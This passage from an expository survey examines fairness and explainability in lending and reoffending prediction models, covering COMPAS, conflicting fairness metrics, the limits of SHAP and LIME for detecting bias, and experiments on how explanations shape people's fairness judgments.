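In Group Y the base rate is 20%, and 200 people would default. The lender refuses 120 of them and 80 of the 800 good borrowers, which makes 200 refusals in total and a false positive rate of 10%. A refusal is equally good evidence of default in both groups, but a good borrower in Group X is four times as likely to be refused. Approval rates also differ, at 50% in Group X and 80% in Group Y.

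The lender could cut the false positive rate in Group X to 10% with a better model for that group, one that still caught 300 defaulters but refused only 50 good borrowers. The PPV in Group X would then rise to 86%, against 60% in Group Y, and people in Group Y could complain that refusals are much less reliable for them. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. Even a perfect model would not produce equal approval rates, as Wu and colleagues point out, because it would approve exactly the people who repay, and a larger share of one group repays.

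In the dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe showed that the score had roughly equal predictive value for Black and White defendants, and ProPublica showed that it had unequal error rates. Chouldechova confirmed both in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended. If the PPV and the FNR had been equal, those base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica reported that it was nearly twice as high, and the additional difference arose mainly because the FNR was lower for Black defendants.

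The equation does not depend on how the model works internally. It applies equally to a points table and to a neural network with billions of weights, so interpretability cannot remove the conflict. A closer look at the data might change the numbers that go into the equation, because recorded base rates can be wrong. For example, Wu and colleagues describe how police who patrol an area more heavily because of past crime then find more crime there.

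Group fairness can also conflict with individual fairness. To equalise error rates, a lender may have to set a different threshold for each group, so two people with the same estimated risk get different decisions. Wu and colleagues suggest minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other, rather than exactly equal. This makes a solution easier to find, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance and the weight given to each kind of error.

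### Is understanding necessary for fairness, or sufficient?

People who write about explanation and fairness often claim much more for explanation than these definitions allow. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) collected such claims in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. Their search, which ran to September 2022, returned 1,003 records. They narrowed these to 122 articles, then followed citations to reach 175. They sorted the claims into seven types. According to these claims, explanations help to achieve fairness in general, make systems seem fairer, and help people report unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, and build their own ideas of fairness into it.

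It is possible to measure and change group fairness without understanding the model. Chouldechova measured the error rates of COMPAS without knowing the formula, and a lender can equalise approval rates by moving the thresholds. Some articles nevertheless treat understanding as necessary, including one quoted by Deck and colleagues that calls it "a precondition for ensuring [AI systems'] safety and fairness". That claim is false for group fairness, but it is close to true by definition for informational fairness, because a person who gets no explanation has not had an adequate one. Even then, a plain account of what the lender checked and how to correct an error may serve the applicant better than a description of the model's calculation.

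A model can be easy to understand and still be grossly unfair. For example, a lender's whole model could be a single rule to refuse everyone who lives in a certain district. Other articles, however, treat understanding as sufficient for fairness. Deck and colleagues quote one that describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness".

Someone can understand a model completely and still not know whether it treats groups equally. The rule from Broward County that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under is easy to understand, but it wrongly labels Black defendants more often. To discover this, one also has to know the ages of the defendants in each group, which the rule does not include.

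*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* constructs two cases that, according to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), have the same predictor and the same statistics for inputs, groups and outcomes, although people would call only one of them discriminatory. The cases differ in what causes what. For example, a thin credit record could result from a person's own choice not to borrow, or from years of refusals by prejudiced lenders. Because the model and the statistics are the same in both cases, someone can distinguish them only by knowing how the data came about.

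Deck and colleagues find three faults in the claims they collected. First, many are vague about which kind of fairness they mean and how explanation would achieve it. Second, many lack a moral argument. Articles often assert, without giving a reason, that it is unfair for a model to use a protected attribute, though using it is sometimes fairer. If students from richer groups can afford to resit an entrance exam, the same mark means different things for different groups, and a model that uses group membership can allow for this. Third, many claims overstate what the methods can do. Feature attributions can indicate whether a model uses a protected attribute, but that is poor evidence of whether it treats groups equally, partly because other features can act as proxies for the attribute.

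The survey also separates observing unfairness from changing it. An explanation may reveal that a lender's model relies heavily on postcodes, but the model will keep relying on them until somebody changes it. An experiment in which explanations expose a bias is therefore not evidence that they reduce it. The survey covers what researchers claim about explanations and does not test what explanations do. Deck and colleagues also kept only articles that made an explicit claim about explanation and fairness, so their sample cannot show how common this optimism is in the wider field.

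### Fair outcomes, unfair reasoning

Understanding and fairness may still be linked. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, argues that a model can pass every standard test of its outcomes and still be unfair in how it reaches those outcomes. In its hypothetical example, a model approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other.

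An invented example shows why this could matter. Approval takes 60 points, and the favoured applicant scores 80 and the other 65. Both then take on the same extra debt, which lowers the favoured applicant's score by 10 points to 70 and the other's by 15 to 50, so only the favoured applicant still passes. The reasoning was already unequal when both were approved, but the approvals alone did not reveal it.

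A sceptic can reply that this is an outcome difference that nobody had tested for yet. An auditor could indeed find it without understanding the model, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in group and varying the debt. Someone who can read the model will find it sooner, though, and will not have to guess which cases to try. If the difference in reasoning never changes a decision, the complaint of unfairness needs another basis. The two applicants might get different advice about how to improve their chances, or it might simply be wrong to hold debt against one group more than another. Gemma 3 may be such a case, because it has an internal signal for racially typical names but equal approval rates.

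Some experiments support treating fairness in outcomes and fairness in reasoning separately. Popoola and Sheppard report that Wang, Huang and Yao tested models on eight datasets, including COMPAS and a German credit dataset, and found that models could be fair in outcomes but unfair in procedure, or the reverse. In Popoola and Sheppard's own experiment on COMPAS, training a model only for fair outcomes made its procedural fairness 14% worse, while training for both improved it by 24%. Another team found that the two goals reinforced each other, which Popoola and Sheppard attribute to that team's particular design.

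All these figures depend on how one measures procedural fairness, which has no agreed formal definition. For Wu and colleagues, it mostly means that the process is open. According to Deck and colleagues, many computer scientists reduce it to whether a model uses protected attributes, while an older account from research on organisations lists six components: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. Explanations might help suppress bias. Correctability, which was missing in Glenn Rodríguez's case, also requires an appeals process.

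Popoola and Sheppard propose a single principle, that explanations should follow the same pattern in every group among people who are alike in everything relevant to the task. The principle is precise, but somebody has to decide what is relevant, which is much of what people disagree about. Because the principle compares explanations, the result can also depend on the tool that produces them. In one of their experiments on reoffending, they measured how stable the explanations were for each group. SHAP alone showed no significant difference between groups (p = 0.96), but SHAP and LIME combined showed one (p = 0.002).

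They also argue that no post-hoc method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify procedural fairness. Their proof sketch relies on an unfair model that behaves fairly whenever an auditor is testing it. The possibility of such a model rules out a guarantee, though an audit of an honest lender could still be useful. With an inherently interpretable model, a checker can read the criteria directly and see whether debt counts the same for everyone. So the argument from unfair reasoning supports models that people can follow much more than it supports explanations added afterwards.

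### What simplicity can cost

Making a model simple enough to follow can make it less fair, a result that Chouldechova cited against Rudin and colleagues. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) consider an institution that ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and admits a fixed share from the top. An applicant's quality depends on their features and not on their group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features of strong applicants. They measure efficiency as the average quality of the people admitted, and equity as the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

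In this model, a rule is simple if it uses only some features and gives everyone who matches on those features the same score, equal to their average quality. Short decision trees work like this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, there is another rule that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity whatever share the institution admits, and strictly better on both for some share.

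Their example is a college that stops reading essays. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants, half from an advantaged group and half from a disadvantaged group, and only those with both a strong school record and a strong essay will do well. In the advantaged group, 400 people have a strong record, and 300 of these also have a strong essay. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 100 and 25. If the college ignores essays, 500 people tie for first place and it has to pick among them at random. If it admits 100, about 65 will do well and about 20 will come from the disadvantaged group.

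Now suppose the college first admits the 25 disadvantaged applicants who have both strengths, then fills the other 75 places at random from the remaining 475 people with strong records. About 72 of the 100 will do well and about 37 will come from the disadvantaged group, both more than before.

Ignoring the essays also gives the college a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with strong records, 75% of the advantaged group have a strong essay and only 25% of the disadvantaged group do. A college that cared only about quality and could not see the essays would take all 100 from the advantaged group. If it read the essays, it would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks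 grew after such laws took effect, possibly because employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

The proof assumes that group membership makes no difference to quality once all the features are known, that every combination of features occurs in both groups, and that there are no coincidental ties in average quality. It also assumes that the advantaged group is more heavily represented at every step up in quality. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* drops this last condition and measures fairness by counting errors, with extra weight on those that hurt the disadvantaged group. Simple rules still do worse, so the result does not depend on those two choices.

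The result is narrower than the general tension between fairness and interpretability that Deepak P and colleagues take it to show. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge, as does Agarwal, that the proof does not cover weighted sums. This excludes the logistic regression that FICO uses, and points tables that add up weighted terms. The better rule may also be easy to read. The college's improved rule has three steps: disadvantaged applicants with both strengths, then everyone else with a strong record, then the rest.

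The improved rule also uses group membership, and the gain in equity depends on it. If the college read everyone's essay but ignored group membership, all 100 people it admitted would do well, but only about 8 would come from the disadvantaged group, fewer than under the simple rule. When the group is a protected attribute such as race, the law may forbid a lender to use it this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the group could be defined by something lawful to use, such as living in a poor area, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a prohibition.

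Their result also shows only that a better rule exists, and a developer with limited data may not find it. They acknowledge that simpler models often predict better on new cases, because complex ones can fit chance patterns in the training data.

Evidence from real datasets is mixed. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, describes an experiment that varied the number of inputs a model could use. The effect on group fairness depended mainly on how the protected attribute, the other inputs and the outcome were correlated. Researchers have also built methods that search for rule lists and decision trees that are accurate, short and fair. The search takes a lot of computing and scales badly, but it may well be practical for a lender with 23 inputs.

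## Detecting bias with explanations

When nobody can follow how a lender's model makes decisions, the lender or an auditor may look for bias with a post-hoc explanation, usually by running LIME or SHAP to see how much weight a protected attribute such as race receives. If the explanation is faithful, a large weight is good evidence that the model uses the attribute. But the weight doesn't reliably show whether the model approves different groups at equal rates, and a weight of zero doesn't rule out bias.

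### Reading the weight on a protected attribute

Suppose the lender's model takes an applicant's group as an input, and it has refused someone in group B. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which an auditor could apply to this refusal. LIME makes altered copies of the application and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for them, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. Some copies change the group, so the sum can include a weight on group. If that weight is six percentage points, being in group B apparently counted against this applicant. The auditor repeats this for many applicants to see whether there is a pattern.

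SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credits each input with the average change in the output when its value becomes known. With only two inputs, group and postcode, there are two orders in which to reveal them, and the formula is short:

credit for group = ½ × [v(group) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(group and postcode) − v(postcode)]

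Here v is the average output when only the inputs in brackets are known. To calculate v(group), the program has to fill in the missing postcode. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP so that the postcode comes from people in the same group. To make the calculation easier, they also allow an estimate that treats the inputs as unrelated and takes the postcode from anyone. Programs often use this estimate, and the choice between the two methods matters a lot for detecting bias.

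In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) explicitly infer bias from the weight a model gives to a protected attribute. They treat equal approval rates as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for that attribute. They tested this on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. They did not have its formula, so they trained a model to imitate it and calculated SHAP values for the imitation. The values for race had an average size of 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random among the defendants, and they concluded that the score was biased. However, the values describe the imitation, which had race as an input but lacked most of the COMPAS questionnaire, so the values for race may reflect the missing information.

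### Two cases that break the inference

A hypothetical model assesses 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. It approves only those who live in one postcode. Eighty members of group A live there, but only 20 members of group B do.

Suppose an applicant from group A lives in the postcode. The model approves half of all applicants, so v(nothing) is 50%. If we know only the applicant's group and draw the postcode from all applicants, the average approval rate is still 50%. If we know the postcode, approval is certain, and learning the group adds nothing. The credit for group is therefore ½ × (50 − 50) + ½ × (100 − 100) = 0, and postcode gets all 50 points. Group gets zero for every other applicant too. LIME also gives group no weight, because changing it never changes the output. The model nevertheless approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

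Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead draws the missing postcode from people in the same group. That makes v(group) 80%, so group gets 15 points and postcode gets 35. This version reveals the proxy, but by assigning points to an input that the model never uses. The lender could truthfully report group's SHAP value as either zero or 15 for the same applicant.

Even the original definition can miss a difference between groups, as Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, prove with a small example. An input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the model's score is simply that input. One group consists of the people at −2 and 2, and the other of those at −1 and 1. The average score is zero in both groups, so learning someone's group does not change the expected score, and group gets no credit under either version. But if a lender approves everyone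 who scores above 1.5, it approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. (SHAP's original definition would reveal this if the auditor applied it to the decisions rather than to the scores.)

The inference can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a lender uses a test of financial knowledge. In group A, 50 people score 60 or more, 20 score in the fifties and 30 score lower. In group B, 20 people score 60 or more, 30 score in the fifties and 50 score lower. The model approves members of group A who score at least 60 and members of group B who score at least 50, so it approves half of each group.

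Suppose an applicant from group B has a score of 55. If we know only the group and draw the score from all 200 applicants, v(group) is 60%, because 120 of them score at least 50. If we know only the score, approval depends on the group, which is equally likely to be A or B, so v(score) is 50%. The credit for group is ½ × (60 − 50) + ½ × (100 − 50) = 30 points, more than the 20 points for the test score. Using Jain and colleagues' rule, we would wrongly conclude that the postcode model has equal approval rates and that the test model has unequal ones.

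Reliance on a protected attribute is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for unequal outcomes. Deck and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey. Mougan and colleagues prove that the inference from one to the other does hold for a model that is a weighted sum of inputs, if the inputs are statistically independent. Independence means that no input can act as a proxy for another, but the inputs in credit records are not independent. Many lenders also leave race out of their models, so there is no weight on race to examine.

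Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the SHAP values of all the other inputs instead. Their program calculates these values for many applicants and trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from them. If the second model does no better than chance, the lender's model passes. The postcode model would fail, because an applicant's SHAP value for postcode predicts their group well.

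They call this a test of "equal treatment" and trace the idea to philosophers who wanted people treated alike regardless of the results. But they prove that any model that passes must give both groups the same distribution of predictions. A lender that counted income the same way for everyone would fail the test if one group earned more. The test is good at finding proxies, but it is a much less convincing definition of equal treatment.

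### Where group differences come from

Some researchers argue that using a protected attribute is unfair in itself, even if outcomes are equal. Deck and colleagues, drawing on Binns, say this view assumes that group differences in the other inputs come from people's own choices rather than from injustice.

In the postcode case, people may have chosen where to live for reasons unrelated to lending. Or lenders may have refused for decades to give members of group B mortgages in the favoured postcode, in which case the model prolongs an old injustice without using group membership as an input. In the test case, someone from group A who scored 55 has a strong complaint if the scores reflect effort. The complaint is weaker if members of group B are just as likely to repay but scored lower because they went to worse schools. The SHAP values are the same under each of these histories, so they cannot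 be used to determine which complaint is right.

### Outcome audits, paired tests and causal decompositions

An auditor who can't rely on attributions has three other main options. An outcome audit compares decisions or errors between groups. A paired test changes only the protected attribute in an application and checks whether the decision changes. A causal decomposition splits the difference between groups into the part that comes directly from the attribute and the parts that come through other inputs. The table applies each option to the two cases, with the easier version of SHAP for comparison.

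| Method | What it needs | Postcode model | Test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Ability to run the model, with group as an input | No weight on group | Weight on group |
| Outcome audit | Decisions and group membership, plus repayment records for error rates | Approval rates of 80% and 20% | Approval rates of 50% and 50% |
| Paired test | Ability to run the model on altered applications | No decision changes | Decisions change for people who score in the fifties |
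| Causal decomposition | Data on applicants and decisions, plus assumptions about what causes what | The whole gap comes through postcode | A direct advantage for group B cancels a disadvantage through test scores |

Of these methods, only an outcome audit measures the gap itself without a theory of its causes. However, it doesn't show which input produced the gap, and it misses effects that cancel out, as they do in the test model.

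A paired test gives firm evidence on the narrower question of whether the attribute itself changes the decision. One such test, using names typical of Black and White Americans, showed almost equal approval rates in Gemma 3. A paired test would not reveal a problem with the postcode model. The auditor could change the postcode too, but would then have to decide which other inputs should change along with the group.

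Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared feature attributions directly with paired tests in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They studied language models that detect hate speech in online comments. For the paired test, they replaced words for one race, sex or religion with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They then checked whether 16 variants of attribution methods gave those words more weight in the comments where the swap changed the model's confidence most.

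The better explanation methods detected bias fairly reliably. One of them measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. Wang and colleagues used it to rank a language model's predictions on comments about race by how much weight the method gave to racial words. Swapping those words changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half of the ranking and 0.09 points in the bottom half. When they asked the model to judge which of its predictions relied on bias, it flagged only 86 out of 4,000, and swapping the racial words had less effect on those than on the rest.

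Attributions were worse at picking the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of each large language model, which differed only in their prompts. The versions' ranking in a paired test on one sample of comments perfectly predicted their ranking in a paired test on another sample, and no attribution method matched this consistently. For differences between groups in accuracy and error rates, neither attributions nor fairness measurements on the first sample predicted the ranking better than chance.

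This result supports using attribution to find suspect predictions, but its practical value is limited. Both methods needed a list of identity words, and anyone with such a list and access to the model can run the paired test directly, often with fewer resources. Attributions would be more useful where the auditor does not know which words to swap, but the experiment did not test that case.

Causal decomposition deals with proxies more directly. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) distinguishes direct discrimination, in which the protected attribute affects the decision, from induced discrimination, in which the influence of an input related to that attribute changes.

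An invented example shows how discrimination can be induced. Suppose loan officers used to take 10 points off the score of everyone in group B. The lender then trains a model on those scores, with group removed from the data. With the same 200 applicants as before, 20 of the 100 people in the favoured postcode belong to group B, so the average deduction there is 2 points. Elsewhere, 80 of the 100 people belong to group B, and the average deduction is 8 points. The model therefore learns to take off 6 points more outside the favoured postcode, although the officers ignored postcodes. The average gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 3.6, but the 20 members of group A who live elsewhere now lose points because most of their neighbours belong to group B.

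A paired test that changes only a person's group can't detect this, because group isn't one of the model's inputs. An attribution would show the weight on postcode, but only someone who knew how the officers had worked could tell that the weight was too large. Grabowicz and colleagues found that leading methods for training fair models can induce this kind of discrimination.

The drawback is that an auditor must make assumptions about which inputs depend on group, which affect each other, and whether anything outside the data affects both. Deck and colleagues warn that these assumptions are strong and may be false. Two auditors could hardly disagree about the size of the 60-point gap between approval rates, but they could divide it in different ways if their assumptions differed.

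### Can race or sex change "alone"?

Paired tests and causal decompositions both rely on the idea of an applicant who is the same in every way except race or sex. Deck and colleagues report an objection by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that this idea may not make sense. Causal diagrams treat features such as occupation or income as effects of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of these features are part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman. If so, changing a person's sex while holding everything else fixed is not well defined, because some of what is held fixed is part of the person's sex.

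Sex is harder to isolate in text than in a spreadsheet, where it is a single column. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gender Bias in Explainability* that in a sentence it can appear in pronouns, in nouns such as "sister" or "actress", or only in the context. If a researcher changes "she" to "he" throughout a job application but leaves in a reference to a girls' school, the edited application describes an unusual applicant rather than a male version of the original one.

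The objection affects how to interpret a paired test more than whether anyone can run one. Changing the name on an application is a well-defined operation, and if the decision changes, the lender has a problem however race is defined. If the decision does not change, the auditor has learned only that the name makes no difference in these applications, not that race makes no difference to how the lender treats people. The objection is more serious for causal decompositions, because they require a clean separation between an attribute and its effects.

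### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation may also be more faithful to the model for one group than for another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this on four datasets, predicting whether adults earn more than $50,000, whether law students pass the bar exam, whether patients die in intensive care, and whether defendants reoffend. They compared five racial groups among the law students, two among the defendants, and men and women in the other two datasets.

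For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network, then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two methods that each build a single simple imitation of the whole model. They measured fidelity, which is how often the explanation's simple formula gives the same prediction as the model. Average fidelity can be high even when fidelity is much lower for one group.

The largest fidelity gaps between groups came from LIME applied to the neural networks. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. On the bar exam data, the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 points below average. On the other two datasets, LIME's gaps were at most 2.4 points. The gaps for logistic regression were also small, probably because LIME's weighted sums resemble that kind of model. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority.

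SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs. This offers limited reassurance, because SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, even if they credit the wrong inputs. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs, which makes explanations easier to read.

They also prove that when an imitation of a model is used to detect bias, its gap between two groups' average predictions differs from the model's gap by exactly the difference between the imitation's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the imitation approves 55% and 45%. The imitation is 5 points too low for group A and 5 too high for group B, so it shows a gap of 10 points when the model's gap is 20.

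In this calculation, errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor using LIME to estimate the gap between the sexes would have been nearly right, although many individual explanations were wrong. Unequal fidelity is therefore a bigger problem for the person who gets the explanation than for someone measuring differences between groups.

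Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's formulas got wrong. This helped on three datasets, but gaps remained. They also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. They took the officer's behaviour from experiments on a different task, so the figure is only illustrative.

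Dhaini and colleagues found similar disparities in language models. They describe a hypothetical case in which a system misdiagnoses a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation for the woman's diagnosis reveals the mistake and her doctor corrects it, while the explanation for the man's makes the wrong diagnosis look sound. They compared six attribution methods on sentences about men and women, using seven measures of how faithful, stable and simple the explanations were. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes.

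The figure overstates the practical problem. In two of the four datasets, the model's task was to identify the sex of the people in a sentence, which makes differences more likely. On the reoffending data, some measures of faithfulness differed in fewer than 40% of runs. With over a thousand sentences for each sex, even small differences easily reach statistical significance. About 55% of all combinations passed the researchers' threshold for effect size, which was set at a level conventionally called small. The largest model had only about 355 million parameters. Still, the disparities persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on sentences that differed only in gendered words, so biased training data can't be the whole explanation.

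A firm can also manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide a model's bias. Popoola and Sheppard regard this risk as inherent in all post-hoc explanation methods.

### What explanations find well

Explanations are much better at revealing inputs that nobody thinks a model should use. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to recognise snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Twelve students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and ten trusted the classifier. After the students saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that influenced the prediction, 25 mentioned the background and only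 three trusted the classifier.

The researchers had planted an obvious fault, and the students may have looked harder the second time because they were answering the same questions again. But LIME also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and almost always in the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these clues was less accurate on the newsgroup messages, at 88.6%, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0%. A developer who compared only the newsgroup results would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

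Explanations are well suited to exposing these faults because a reader can recognise them on sight. Snow is not a reason to call an animal a wolf, even if the two are correlated in the data, and a patient's ID number (another example from Ribeiro and colleagues) is not a reason to predict a disease. A single faithful explanation can be enough to alert the reader to the problem. Postcode and income are harder to judge because they can be legitimate reasons and proxies at the same time. A lender who sees a large weight on postcode still has to compare where the groups live, count the approvals, and check whether postcode predicts repayment once other inputs are known.

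Most explanation tools leave the user to work out whether a model is biased. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) tried four tools on models trained to predict COMPAS scores. All four identified influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of protected attributes or for finding problems in data preparation.

In one of their models, a logistic regression, being under 25 and being African American were the two factors that most raised the chance of a "High Risk" label. This is a strong reason to investigate COMPAS for racial bias. But the model grouped ages into the same broad bands as ProPublica's regression, so some of the weight it gave to race may be due to age.

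## How explanations affect people's judgments of fairness

A loan officer may overrule the model after reading an explanation, and an applicant may complain, but probably only if the explanation leaves them thinking something is wrong. So it matters what people conclude about fairness from an explanation, and whether they are right.

### Perceived fairness and accurate judgment

An explanation can make people feel that a system is fair, or it can help them tell fair systems from unfair ones. The claims that Deck and colleagues collected include both effects, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the home-credit lender has one model that treats groups alike and another that marks down group B, and people rate both at 4 out of 7 for fairness. If an explanation raises both ratings to 5, people see both models as fairer but are no better at telling them apart. If it instead moves the fair model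 to 6 and the unfair one to 2, the average stays at 4, but people now judge both models correctly.

The only defensible aim for explanations is to make people's judgments of fairness more accurate. People harmed by an unfair model are less likely to object if an explanation improves opinion of it, whereas a better opinion of a fair model is welcome because it is correct. Courts, and perhaps lenders, work better when people trust them, but an unfair lender does not deserve that trust. Deck and colleagues quote a finding by Starke and others that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand a biased distribution, which means those explanations made judgments more accurate.

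### Which explanations expose which problems

To test whether people judge fairness accurately, researchers need systems that differ in fairness. For *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data from Broward County to predict reoffending, with race as one of the inputs. They trained a second version on data altered to reduce racial bias. The weight on being African American changed from 0.177 to −0.036, and the two versions were about equally accurate (67.1% and 67.6%).

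In September 2018 they recruited 160 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant saw one of the two models and one of four styles of explanation, and considered six defendants. For two of the six, a change of race alone would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend, saw the model's prediction and the explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made the prediction.

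| Style | What participants saw | What it brought to their attention |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for how much each input counts in the model | How the model weighs inputs, such as past convictions |
| Demographic | For each of the defendant's characteristics, the share of people with it who had the predicted outcome | Possible bias in the underlying data |
| Sensitivity | Changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction | Individual cases in which race was decisive |
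| Case-based | The share of identical people in the data who had the predicted outcome | Predictions with little evidence behind them |

On average, participants' judgments went in the right direction. They rated the original model as less fair than the corrected one, and gave lower ratings when race was decisive. Sensitivity explanations made the difference between individual cases significantly clearer than influence explanations did. One sensitivity explanation stated that a defendant, Nolan, would have received the opposite prediction if he had been "Caucasian". This effect is unsurprising, because such an explanation gives readers the result of a paired test in which only race changes.

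Case-based explanations tended to get the lowest fairness ratings, and the participants had reason to rate them low. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, fewer than half of the people with the same features as the defendant had the outcome that the explanation was meant to justify.

Participants' prior views made a large difference to their fairness ratings. About a third considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and this group rated the original model no less fair than the corrected one. Sensitivity explanations, which can show that race decided a case, lowered the ratings only of people who already objected to using race. People who trusted machine learning gave higher ratings in general, and influence and demographic explanations raised their confidence further.

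Every participant in this experiment saw some explanation, so it cannot show how much any style improves on a prediction alone. The bias also came from an input labelled "race", which is the easiest kind to notice. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested both direct and less obvious bias in predictions about whether borrowers would repay on time. Explanations helped people notice bias when the model used gender directly, but not when it used a proxy for gender. In both cases, explanations made people more likely to agree with the biased predictions. Telling participants about the bias helped when the model used a proxy.

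Some participants who saw explanations wrote that gender should not be a deciding factor and tried to ignore it. But one understood the explanation and took the bias as evidence, accepting a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to complete their loans.

### Correcting unfair recommendations

Noticing that a system is unfair is of limited use to a loan officer who can't tell which recommendations to overrule. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people recruited online to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. All participants saw the same AI recommendations and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Six recommendations were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes: three female professors were labelled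 as teachers, and three male teachers as professors.

One group saw no explanation. The other two each saw LIME highlight the words that mattered most to a different model. One model used only words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used only words that predict gender, including "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so any difference in how people responded came from the explanations.

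Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy. Participants got 59.5% right without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences could be due to chance. (Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%.) But the explanations changed how fair the model seemed. On a five-point scale, participants rated its fairness 3.53 on average with job-related words and 2.54 with gendered ones, although its decisions were identical.

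People who thought the model unfair overruled it more often. Those who rated it least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair rejected 31%. But the people who overruled it more rejected correct recommendations as well as mistaken ones, and mistaken ones made up no larger a share of their rejections.

The explanations still changed group fairness. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male professors. Gendered explanations cut this gap from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, because participants misjudged fewer women and more men. Job-related explanations widened the gap. An auditor comparing error rates would rightly record an improvement with gendered explanations, but the participants had become no better at finding mistakes. They had reacted to seeing gendered words, and the same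 reaction would do harm where a model uses group membership to correct for an existing disadvantage.

People defer a great deal to AI recommendations even without explanations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, which gave 1,526 usable decisions. Participants chose three of five candidates for interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, so choosing three meant favouring one group by two to one. When participants saw no recommendations or balanced ones, they favoured each group about equally often.

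When the simulated AI recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-White candidates, participants favoured those candidates about as often. When the AI's biases were milder and modelled on those of real language models, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations. Even participants who called the recommendations poor largely followed them. Those who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who defied stereotypes up to 13% more often, though no individual comparison was statistically significant.

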